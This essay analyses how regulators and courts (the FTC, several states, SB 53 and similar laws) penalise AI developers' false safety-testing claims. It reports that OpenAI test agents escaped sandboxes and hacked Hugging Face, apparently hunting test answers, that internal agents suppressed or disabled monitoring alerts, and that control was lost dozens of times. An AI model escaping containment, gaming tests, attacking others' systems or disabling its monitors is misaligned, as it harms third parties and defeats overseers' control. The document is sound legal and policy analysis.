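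The FTC appears not to have filed a complaint against either company by early December 2026. If it does, the case could concern privacy or unfair practices rather than test reports. Politics may also affect the outcome, because Ferguson both leads the FTC and helps set the government's policy toward these companies as co-chair of the administration's Super Intelligence Force. In October, the force announced that AI companies must report and fix security incidents immediately.

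### When a broken promise becomes a deception

On September 29, the day before the FTC confirmed its investigation, technology leaders signed a "self-regulatory AI accord" at the White House, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*. If a company tells customers that it follows a voluntary code and then breaks it, the FTC can treat the claim as deceptive, although the FTC Act does not oblige companies to keep every public promise.

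In 2012, the FTC alleged that Google had falsely claimed to follow the voluntary code of an online advertising group, which required members to disclose how they collected data. According to the FTC, the claim was false because Google had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. Google agreed to pay $22.5 million. The FTC could seek a penalty because Google was already under an order from an earlier privacy case.

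Suppose an AI developer pledges that outsiders will test every new model, and its website says it honors the pledge. If it then releases a model that no outsider has tested, the statement on the website becomes false. The FTC could challenge that statement even if the developer meant to keep the pledge when it signed.

The case would be weaker if the developer had signed the pledge but never mentioned it to customers. The FTC might argue that customers had read about the pledge in the news and assumed the developer was keeping it. The agency would also need a promise specific enough to show that the developer broke it, such as one to complete a particular test before release. A promise to "develop AI responsibly" would probably be too vague. Whether the White House accord could support a deception case depends on what the signatories promised and what they have since told customers.

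A developer could instead openly withdraw its promise before breaking it. That would stop it from misleading new customers, but some existing customers might have signed long contracts because of the promise. In 2004 the FTC challenged a similar change by Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program. The company had promised not to share customers' personal information, then rewrote its privacy policy to allow sharing and applied the new policy to information it already held. The FTC called this unfair. To use the same theory against an AI developer, the agency would have to show that the change had caused or was likely to cause substantial injury.

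## State lawsuits over OpenAI's safety claims

Every American state has a consumer protection law like the FTC Act. Most of these laws let the attorney general seek a fine for a first deception, which the FTC usually cannot do. In 2026, several states sued OpenAI under these laws. Most of the suits concern what ChatGPT does to its users, but California's, filed on November 16, challenges OpenAI's public statements about how it tests its models.

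### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in sandboxes, computer environments meant to be cut off from the internet. Hundreds of AI agents running on those models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face concluded the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents accessed five customer datasets. The known damage was limited to computer systems and data.

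California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He then sued both the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit company it oversees, OpenAI Group PBC.

### What California says OpenAI misstated

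The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured its users and the public that it had proper safeguards throughout development, including robust monitoring and sandboxes strong enough to stop a model from breaking out and doing damage. It also alleges that OpenAI described its experimental test sessions as strictly controlled and constantly overseen.

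California, by contrast, alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively, and deliberately removed safeguards from them during experiments. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. The state adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

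The state also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own policies. For example, it alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring called for in its frontier AI framework, the Preparedness Framework (Headwaters Wire, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*, 2026).

California's case depends heavily on OpenAI's exact words. A claim to monitor every test run would be easier to disprove than a claim that monitoring was "robust", which OpenAI could defend as puffery or an honest opinion. The state has to show what the sandboxes and monitoring were like when OpenAI described them, which the escape alone doesn't prove. Its allegations about earlier warning signs and neglected policies may therefore help it more than the attack itself.

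Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's later disclosures. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state relies on an October report in which OpenAI said that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If OpenAI discovered this only after it had praised its monitoring, the report suggests that the praise was inaccurate, but not that OpenAI was lying. The state could still win, because California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) does not require proof of intent.

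The two sides may also dispute how many incidents there were. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Publishing a partial list would be a half-truth if OpenAI implied that the list was complete, but much less clearly so if OpenAI had called it a selection or was still investigating the rest. The totals also depend on what counts as losing control, which might include both an agent opening one forbidden web page and an agent attacking another company.

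OpenAI might argue that the First Amendment gives its safety statements more protection than advertising because they contribute to a public debate about AI safety. Nike made a similar argument after an activist, Marc Kasky, sued it in 1998 under the UCL and California's false advertising law. Kasky alleged that Nike had made false statements, in press releases and letters, about working conditions in the Asian factories that made its shoes. In 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that these statements could count as commercial speech because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to potential customers. A state may punish commercial speech if it is misleading. The case settled before any court decided whether Nike's claims were true. By the same reasoning, California can challenge what OpenAI tells customers about its testing even if OpenAI said nothing false about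 the finished product.

### The legal claims

The caption of California's complaint cites only the UCL and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act to remove a public nuisance. The caption does not cite SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, and neither Boone nor Xinhua mentions an SB 53 claim.

The caption does not rule out an indirect use of SB 53, because a plaintiff can prove a practice "unlawful" under the UCL by showing that it broke another law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the alleged monitoring failure could support such an argument. But the state can also use that failure as evidence that OpenAI's assurances were misleading. Mission Local reported that, according to the state, the Hugging Face incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. That threshold applies to the duty to report incidents, not to the separate ban on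 false statements.

California could win its public nuisance claim even if everything OpenAI had published was accurate. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a community's shared rights, such as a factory's fumes drifting over a town. California argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

Nuisance cases can be expensive. In 2014 a California judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for removing lead paint from homes, because they or their predecessors had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. An appeals court narrowed the order, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. The fund was meant to pay for removing the hazard, not to compensate people already poisoned by the paint. An order against OpenAI would similarly aim to make its testing safe, so its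 cost need not depend on the size of a possible catastrophe. However, the judge would have to decide what safe testing requires, which is much harder than comparing a statement with a log file.

### What California wants and how OpenAI replied

California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged violations and remove the nuisance. It asks for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the UCL, so the total will depend on how the court counts violations. It also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

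Giving up profits would cancel a developer's gain from a misstatement, but only when the state wins. A developer that expected to lose half of such cases would still gain on average unless it also had to pay a penalty. It may also be hard to work out how much of OpenAI's profit came from its statements about sandboxes, since many people who pay for ChatGPT have probably never read those statements.

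OpenAI had already described the escape in an August report and promised more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. After California sued, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI said in its fuller statement, quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), that it had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards.

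Evidence that other labs have lost control of their agents would help OpenAI argue that the problem is difficult, but it would not show that OpenAI described its own monitoring accurately. The improvements since July don't answer the deception claim either, because it concerns earlier statements, but they could matter to a judge deciding whether a court order against OpenAI is still needed.

OpenAI called its efforts "extensive and transparent" and said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. But California alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoena with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

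### Suits over ChatGPT's safety for users

Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026. The state's *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) challenges OpenAI's marketing of ChatGPT as safe, trustworthy and reliable. It cites OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and social media posts assuring parents that teenagers could use ChatGPT safely. It also cites advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business. Florida alleges that these advertisements did not warn viewers that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

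One of the statements Florida quotes does concern a test. OpenAI said its ChatGPT agent, a version that carries out tasks on a computer, did much better than humans on "realistic data science tasks". To show that ChatGPT is unreliable, Florida cites a study in which AI chatbots made errors in about 45% of their answers about world events. But a chatbot can be good at data science and bad at summarizing the news, so Florida would need evidence about the data science tasks to prove that OpenAI misreported its test.

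Florida also claims that OpenAI's misrepresentations and carelessness helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and left children addicted to the chatbot. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance among the state's legal theories, along with its consumer protection law. Florida wants damages as well as civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, so its suit combines harm-based and act-based sanctions. To win damages, Florida would have to prove that OpenAI's conduct caused the injuries, which is likely to be far harder than proving that an advertisement misled people.

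Eight more states sued on October 14. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Like Florida, they describe injuries. According to Boone's summary, they claim that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or hurt others. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

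These suits are weaker evidence than California's of how courts will treat false test reports. A state could prove that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers without showing that OpenAI had misreported any safety evaluation. The states do not have to prove an injury to show that the marketing was deceptive, but a judge who hears about suicides and misleading advertisements in the same case may find it hard to consider them separately.

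### Why Florida and Texas sued Sam Altman

Florida also sued Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It alleges that Altman personally directed ChatGPT's design, safety policies and release, chose which features to launch, and profited from those decisions. It also quotes him promoting GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Florida needs allegations like these because running a company does not by itself make an executive liable for the company's deception. The state has to show that Altman either took part in the conduct or controlled and approved it.

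Texas sued on October 23 and named Altman too. Under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act, people can be personally liable for false statements they make on a company's behalf. In *Miller v. Keyser* (2002), the Texas Supreme Court applied this rule to a homebuilder's salesman who had misdescribed the size of buyers' lots, even though he was doing his job and might not have known the descriptions were wrong. An executive who tells customers that outsiders have tested a model could face the same kind of claim.

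Suing an executive could deter lying where a corporate fine would not, because an executive who leaves before the company pays would still owe a personal penalty. That penalty could also be far below $5 billion and still influence someone who stands to gain a few million dollars from the lie. A founder with a large stake, though, could gain much more.

### Pieces Technologies and its hallucination rate

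Texas had already used its deceptive practices law against an AI company without any reported injury. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarized patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals gave it patient data in real time. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000, a claim that its software almost never made up anything serious about a patient.

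Texas attorney general Ken Paxton investigated Pieces and concluded that its accuracy figures were probably wrong and that it might have deceived hospitals about the safety of its software. Pieces denied breaking the law and maintained that it had represented its hallucination rate accurately. In September 2024 the two sides announced a settlement, which Texas calls an assurance of voluntary compliance, and Pieces paid no penalty.

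A rate this low takes a lot of testing to support. If reviewers found no severe hallucinations in 10,000 summaries, the true rate could still easily be one in 5,000. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 independent summaries and find none. The result would also depend on what they counted as "severe" and whether they noticed every error. If Pieces lacked such evidence, Texas could challenge the number without finding a patient the software had harmed.

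For five years, the settlement requires Pieces either to define any such figure in its marketing and explain the calculation, or to have an independent auditor substantiate the claim. Pieces must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products. The assurance is not an admission of wrongdoing, but under Texas law a later breach counts as initial evidence of a violation, which the company must then rebut.

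These terms would apply well to a frontier developer that advertised a precise figure, such as the share of attacks its safeguards block. The developer would have to explain what it counted as an attack, and customers could compare its method with a competitor's. But Pieces had to do little more than pay its legal fees and comply with the settlement, so the case probably did not frighten larger companies.

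### Private plaintiffs and the UCL

On November 12, four days before California sued, four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the UCL. They seek only an injunction, arguing in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent their systems from causing harm and "must be stopped".

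California accuses OpenAI of making its testing sound safer than it was. The advocacy groups instead rely on the companies' warnings, which they believe. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated a roughly 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly", and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. A developer that described the danger accurately would have a good defense to a deception claim, but these plaintiffs could use its statements as further evidence.

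The attorney general can sue under the UCL without showing that anyone lost anything, but private plaintiffs must have suffered an actual injury and lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. California voters added this requirement in 2004 by passing Proposition 64. Before then, anyone could sue on behalf of the public, as Kasky did when he sued Nike without claiming any loss of his own. Some lawyers abused this rule by threatening large numbers of small businesses over trivial violations.

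The loss can be small. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court allowed a suit by people who had bought locks falsely labeled "Made in U.S.A." The locks worked, but the buyers said they would not have bought them without the label. A business could make the same argument if it paid for an AI model because the developer falsely claimed that outsiders had tested it, even if the model never malfunctioned.

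Advocacy groups may be able to sue over money they spent responding to a company's conduct, even though they have usually not bought anything in reliance on a false claim. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the staff of a doctors' association had spent 200 to 250 hours helping members deal with an insurer's policy. The California Supreme Court held that diverting paid staff time could count as lost money, as long as the work was separate from preparing the lawsuit.

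Public Citizen and its fellow plaintiffs could point to staff time spent responding to rogue AI agents. The companies would probably answer that these groups campaign about technology anyway, so the alleged violations cost them nothing extra. Even if the groups win, the UCL does not let private plaintiffs collect civil penalties or damages. They can obtain an injunction and recover any money a company took from them.

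### Suing without harm, in law and in practice

California could have challenged OpenAI's statements about monitoring before any agent escaped, but it opened its investigation only after the Hugging Face attack. Florida and the eight states could have challenged the marketing of ChatGPT without mentioning a death, but they built their cases around people it had allegedly hurt. Among the state actions described here, only the Pieces settlement clearly came before any reported harm, and it concerned a number in the company's marketing.

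There are only a few cases, and states may have dropped or quietly settled others, but the pattern is easy to explain. An attorney general has limited staff and no routine access to a developer's test records, so a public incident helps the office decide what to investigate. A suit is also easier to justify to voters and judges when residents have been injured.

A state can sometimes wait for an incident without bringing back the judgment-proof problem. The Hugging Face attack was serious, but OpenAI survived it and can still pay a penalty. If small failures usually come before large ones, a state can punish a misstatement after a small failure exposes it. Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets gains $1 billion by lying about its monitoring. If there is a 10% chance that a small escape exposes the lie, and the state then has an even chance of winning, the chance of a penalty, q,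 is 5%. To deter the lie, the penalty must be $20 billion, which the developer could pay.

Other dangers may give less warning. The first biological weapon that a model helps someone make might kill thousands of people. Because a lie about biological weapons tests is so unlikely to be discovered early, the penalty needed to deter it could again exceed everything the developer owns.

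## Laws that forbid false statements about catastrophic AI risk

Securities and consumer protection laws mostly punish a developer for what it chooses to tell investors and customers, so officials have little to check if it publishes little about its tests. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments. It also bans false statements, and the state can penalize the developer if the summary is false.

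Suppose an outside laboratory spends one afternoon testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the developer writes in its summary that the laboratory "examined the model in depth", an official can check that claim against the laboratory's records. The developer breaks the law when it publishes the sentence, even if nobody ever misuses the model.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, explains that developers only have to describe whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The legislature did not set a standard for the tests themselves, so officials don't have to decide how to test a frontier model, but a developer can satisfy the duty with an honest account of weak testing.

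### Who must publish, and what

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any used for later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model, covering basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Only large developers must add summaries of risk assessments. All of this can go in a system card. The law does not require developers to hire outside evaluators, so one that used none can lawfully say so.

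The law, as reproduced by AGORA, requires a large developer's published framework to cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets its danger thresholds, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using its own models internally.

A developer must publish the report only when it releases a model, and lending a model to a laboratory for testing does not count. For models used internally, a large developer sends summaries of its risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, so the public may learn little about experimental models like the ones that attacked Hugging Face. But the ban on false statements has no exception for confidential documents, so it presumably covers the summaries.

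If a developer redacts a published document, it must keep the removed information for five years. This lets the state check later whether the redactions made the published version misleading.

### The ban and the penalty

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not misstate how they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. Both rules apply to blog posts and interviews as well as to the documents the law requires.

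However, the penalty clause applies only to large developers. A start-up with a frontier model and $300 million in revenue would break the law by lying about its tests for biological weapons risk, but SB 53 provides no fine for it. The state might still sue the start-up under the UCL for an unlawful business practice. Because the $500 million threshold counts only revenue, a company with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue would also avoid the fine.

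The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and from information that is already public in substantially the same form. A fall in share value does not count toward the $1 billion of property damage.

The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith does not excuse a developer for failing to follow its framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every model for hacking ability, skips one by mistake and then announces that it tested them all. If the announcement was sincere and reasonable, the developer has not broken the ban on false statements, but the state can still seek a penalty for the skipped test.

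Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. The penalty depends on how severe the violation is, up to $1 million per violation. The law does not explain how to count violations, so if a developer repeats one false sentence in a system card, a blog post and a letter to the state, a court might find one violation or three.

### How the legislature weakened the bill

SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a more demanding bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The state senate passed an early version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0. Lawmakers then narrowed the bill in response to opponents, including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association. Anthropic supported the bill.

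According to the analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. They also added the good-faith exception, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and made the assessments of internally used models confidential.

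Losing the audits may matter more than the smaller fine. An auditor could have compared a developer's claims with its records before anyone suspected a problem, which would have raised the chance of discovery, q. Without audits, the attorney general relies more on employees, outside critics and incidents to reveal false statements.

The drafters of California's AI law also weakened the duty to report incidents by narrowing several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. A developer that loses control of a model, for example, generally has to report it only if someone dies or is physically injured. The Hugging Face attack, which injured nobody, fell outside the law's rules, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The law can penalize a false statement before anyone is hurt, but a reporting duty that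 begins only after an injury doesn't help officials find the false statement before then.

In August 2026 OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, asked California to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity and the monitoring of models during training and evaluation. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules might be necessary but could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that cannot afford them. A monitoring requirement would regulate developers' conduct rather than their statements, but officials could compare the resulting logs with a developer's claims.

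### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5, 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, the lower of two danger levels in its Preparedness Framework. Within days the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards the framework required.

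The dispute is about the row for High cybersecurity capability in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The safeguards column requires protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", which are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer or works against it. That column does not mention how long the model can work on its own, but the risks column describes the danger that a model could escape sandboxes or monitoring "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

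The Midas Project took the safeguards column as written and concluded that OpenAI needed the protections because the model had High capability. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring the protections only for a model that also has long-range autonomy. OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it would clarify the wording in future versions.

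OpenAI's reading has some support. The column's heading calls the safeguards "risk-specific", and the only risk in that row that misalignment safeguards would obviously address is the one involving autonomy. But the same column states other conditions explicitly, such as requiring safeguards against misuse only "for external deployment". If OpenAI had wanted autonomy to be a condition, the natural place to write it was beside the safeguard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside reader's summary written before the dispute began, says that High cybersecurity capability "probably" triggers the misalignment safeguards.

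In another of the framework's tables, the row on long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has High capability in any category. Taken literally, this would cover every model that OpenAI had already classed as High for biology. The rule makes more sense if OpenAI meant it only for models that also have long-range autonomy, which supports the company's position. On balance, the Midas Project's reading fits the words of the disputed row better, but OpenAI's is not absurd.

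Even on OpenAI's reading, the company needed good reason to believe that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which measures how well a model completes command-line tasks. A spokesperson said internal experts had confirmed the conclusion.

Other evidence in the system card is mixed. OpenAI reported that the model's results in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government testing center found that the model was still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in one set of tests by Irregular, an outside security laboratory.

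OpenAI treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of ability. It did not take the same precaution with long-range autonomy, even though its tests for that were weaker. One of the Midas Project's objections was that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked long-range autonomy, the ability that would have made the safeguards compulsory.

OpenAI had some protection from monitoring internal use of its coding models, which it had done for about five months. But it examined the models' work only after it was done, and OpenAI conceded that this monitoring would not have been adequate for a formal report on safeguards against the risks of internal use.

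### What happened after the allegation

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it was complying with SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public case about the release appears to have followed.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal obligations. OpenAI designates the document as its framework under SB 53. The document leaves out the disputed rule about misalignment safeguards, and OpenAI instead promises "appropriate" safety mitigations. It also says OpenAI "may" seek the views of outside experts, which does not commit the company to doing so.

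The Preparedness Framework remains in use, and OpenAI says the two documents together set out its practices. But SB 53 requires a developer to follow its frontier AI framework, not every safety policy it has published. A case about the February release would therefore have to establish which document was OpenAI's framework under the law at that time.

The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a model that reaches "Critical", the higher danger level, until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Frontier Governance Framework describes a nearly identical level of hacking ability but does not repeat the promise to halt. This difference became important in July, after the attack on Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines* that several experts thought the models had reached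 "Critical".

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought the models fell into the Critical category on a plain reading of the definition. But he told Nolan that OpenAI could dispute this, because the definition refers to finding unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and nobody had shown that the models could find the most severe ones. He also asked again about the misalignment safeguards, since a model that had attacked another company for days clearly seemed to have long-range autonomy. In August OpenAI announced that its next model, Astra, had reached a critical cybersecurity threshold, and it paused some internal work on the model until security was stronger.

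If OpenAI had ignored the promise to halt, California might have struggled to prove that the company had breached the Frontier Governance Framework. The state could still have challenged a false claim that OpenAI had kept the promise, because the ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk also covers the Preparedness Framework, whatever its legal status.

### Why ambiguity protects a developer

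An ambiguous framework helps a developer in two ways. If the state alleges that the developer broke its framework, the developer can argue for whichever meaning it satisfied. If the court rejects that meaning, the developer has broken the framework but may still escape liability for claiming that it complied, because the claim may have been reasonable and made in good faith.

The FTC holds advertisers liable if any reasonable reading of their ads is false, so they have a reason to write clearly. But under SB 53, a developer gains by making a statement that has a second meaning, provided it can show that it sincerely relied on that meaning.

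The developer's own records could defeat that defense. If employees had described the safeguards as compulsory until they realized that the safeguards would delay a release, the later reading would look insincere. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model. OpenAI did publish its interpretation in the system card, but only on release day, so outsiders had no chance to object first.

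Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. If they applied a similar rule to frameworks, developers would benefit much less from vague wording, and the legislature instructed courts to interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes. But a framework is not a contract, and courts can be reluctant to penalize someone for breaking an unclear rule.

Unclear wording lowers the chance of punishment even when the facts are public. Suppose officials discover 20% of developers' false claims that they followed a framework, but unclear wording gives developers a 50% chance of winning in court. The chance of discovery and punishment, q, then falls from 20% to 10%. For a developer that gains $1 billion from a false claim, the penalty needed to deter it doubles from $5 billion to $10 billion.

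### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act copies California's ban on false statements but sets a different reporting deadline and different penalties. A large developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York, like California, cut its penalties by 90% during negotiations, from $10 million and $30 million in the version the legislature first passed.

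Illinois's SB 315, like the RAISE Act, takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. This is roughly the requirement that California removed. An auditor examining the records each year could discover a false claim about a test without waiting for an accident, though a developer could keep making the claim until the next audit.

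Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since August 2, 2026, it has also been able to fine a company that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Act has required companies that offer these models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2, 2025, but they have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance.

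The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in revenue could be fined €600 million for misleading the Commission about a test. Giving false answers to national authorities or to the bodies that certify high-risk AI systems is a separate offense. The maximum fine for most companies is €7.5 million or 1% of revenue, whichever is higher.

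These information offenses do not cover everything a company tells the public. If a developer exaggerated its testing in a blog post but answered the Commission accurately, officials would need another rule, such as European consumer law, to penalize the post. In California, the post could violate the law on catastrophic risk statements.

| Law | In force | False statements covered | Independent audits |
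|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | January 2026 | Statements to anyone about catastrophic risk, or about following the framework | Not required |
| RAISE Act (New York) | January 2027 | Much the same as California | Not required |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | January 2027 | Similar to California | Every year from 2028 |
| AI Act (EU), for general-purpose models | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Information supplied to the Commission | Not required every year |

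### Evaluators and the lack of cases

SB 53 does not bind outside evaluators, because a laboratory that only tests models is not a frontier developer. If a laboratory runs 50 trials but reports 500, and a developer with no reason to doubt the figure publishes it in a system card, neither owes a penalty under SB 53. The developer can rely on the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

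New York's ban also covers developers but not the auditors they hire. The Illinois ban appears to have the same limit, although audits will make auditors' honesty more important. The EU's fines for false information about general-purpose models fall on the models' providers. The AI Act allows fines against certification bodies, but those bodies assess high-risk systems such as some medical devices, not frontier models.

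Evaluators are still subject to more general laws. A developer could sue an evaluator for breach of contract or fraud, and the FTC could challenge a commercial evaluator's deceptive claims about its services. But the frontier AI laws mostly leave out the small evaluators that are hardest to deter with fines.

By early December 2026, no government appears to have brought a case under any of these rules on false statements. California's suit against OpenAI relies on the state's older consumer protection and nuisance laws. The New York and Illinois bans have not taken effect, and the Commission has been able to impose fines for only four months. Courts therefore have not yet decided what "materially" means in SB 53, how to count violations, or when a developer's reading of its own framework is reasonable.

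### The threat of federal preemption

Congress could override the state laws before courts answer those questions. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal a state law by order. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of a federal AI law, and OpenAI published its own proposal the same week. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* explains that OpenAI wants "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt the approach of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as national law. If Congress copied the ban on false statements, developers would face one national rule, perhaps enforced by a federal agency instead of state attorneys general. If it overrode the state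 laws without copying the ban, officials would have to rely on securities and consumer protection law again, and a broadly worded statute could limit some state consumer cases too.

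## How a false test report is discovered

Under any of these laws, an official can punish a false test report only after learning that it is false. If a catastrophe reveals the falsehood, the developer may no longer be able to pay. An employee might reveal it sooner, the developer might have to hand over documents that contradict the report, or outsiders might repeat the test or audit the developer's records. The chance of discovery and punishment, q, depends on how well these methods work before any harm occurs.

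### Employees who sue for the government

The employees who run a safety evaluation may be the first to know that the published result is wrong. They could lose their jobs for reporting it, so some laws offer them a share of the money the government recovers.

The most generous whistleblower law is the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly deceives the federal government to get paid can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. A private person, called a relator, can sue on the government's behalf and receive 15% to 30% of any recovery, according to Whistleblower Law Collaborative, a law firm that represents relators. The relator files the complaint under seal, which keeps the case secret while the Justice Department investigates.

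MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defense contractor, gave the government a false cybersecurity score, which is similar to a false AI test result. Its Army and Air Force contracts required it to adopt 110 cybersecurity controls, and military rules required it to report a score for how fully it had done so. Scores can range from −203 to 110, according to the US Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2025). In January 2021, MORSECORP reported a score of 104.

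Kevin Berich, MORSECORP's head of security, alleged that he noticed violations within weeks of joining the company. According to Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025), he claimed that senior executives repeatedly disregarded his concerns before agreeing to hire an outside assessor. The company hired a consultant in May 2022. In July, the consultant put the company's score at −142 and told it that it had fully adopted only about 22% of the controls, but MORSECORP left its score of 104 in the government's database.

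Berich sued in January 2023, and the government subpoenaed MORSECORP in March. In June the company finally replaced its score of 104 with a new outside score of 57. It reported 82 in October and a perfect 110 in May 2024.

In March 2025 MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million plus interest, half of it as restitution. Berich received 18.5%, or $851,000, and the company paid almost $199,000 toward his legal costs. MORSECORP admitted the facts about its scores and missing controls. In *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, the US Department of Justice also alleged that the company knew it was not complying, but did not allege that anyone had stolen military data.

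The outside assessment produced an accurate score, but the government did not learn from it that the earlier score was wrong. Crowell & Moring note that no rule expressly required MORSECORP to update its score after receiving the consultant's. The government found out because an employee knew both scores and could earn money by reporting them.

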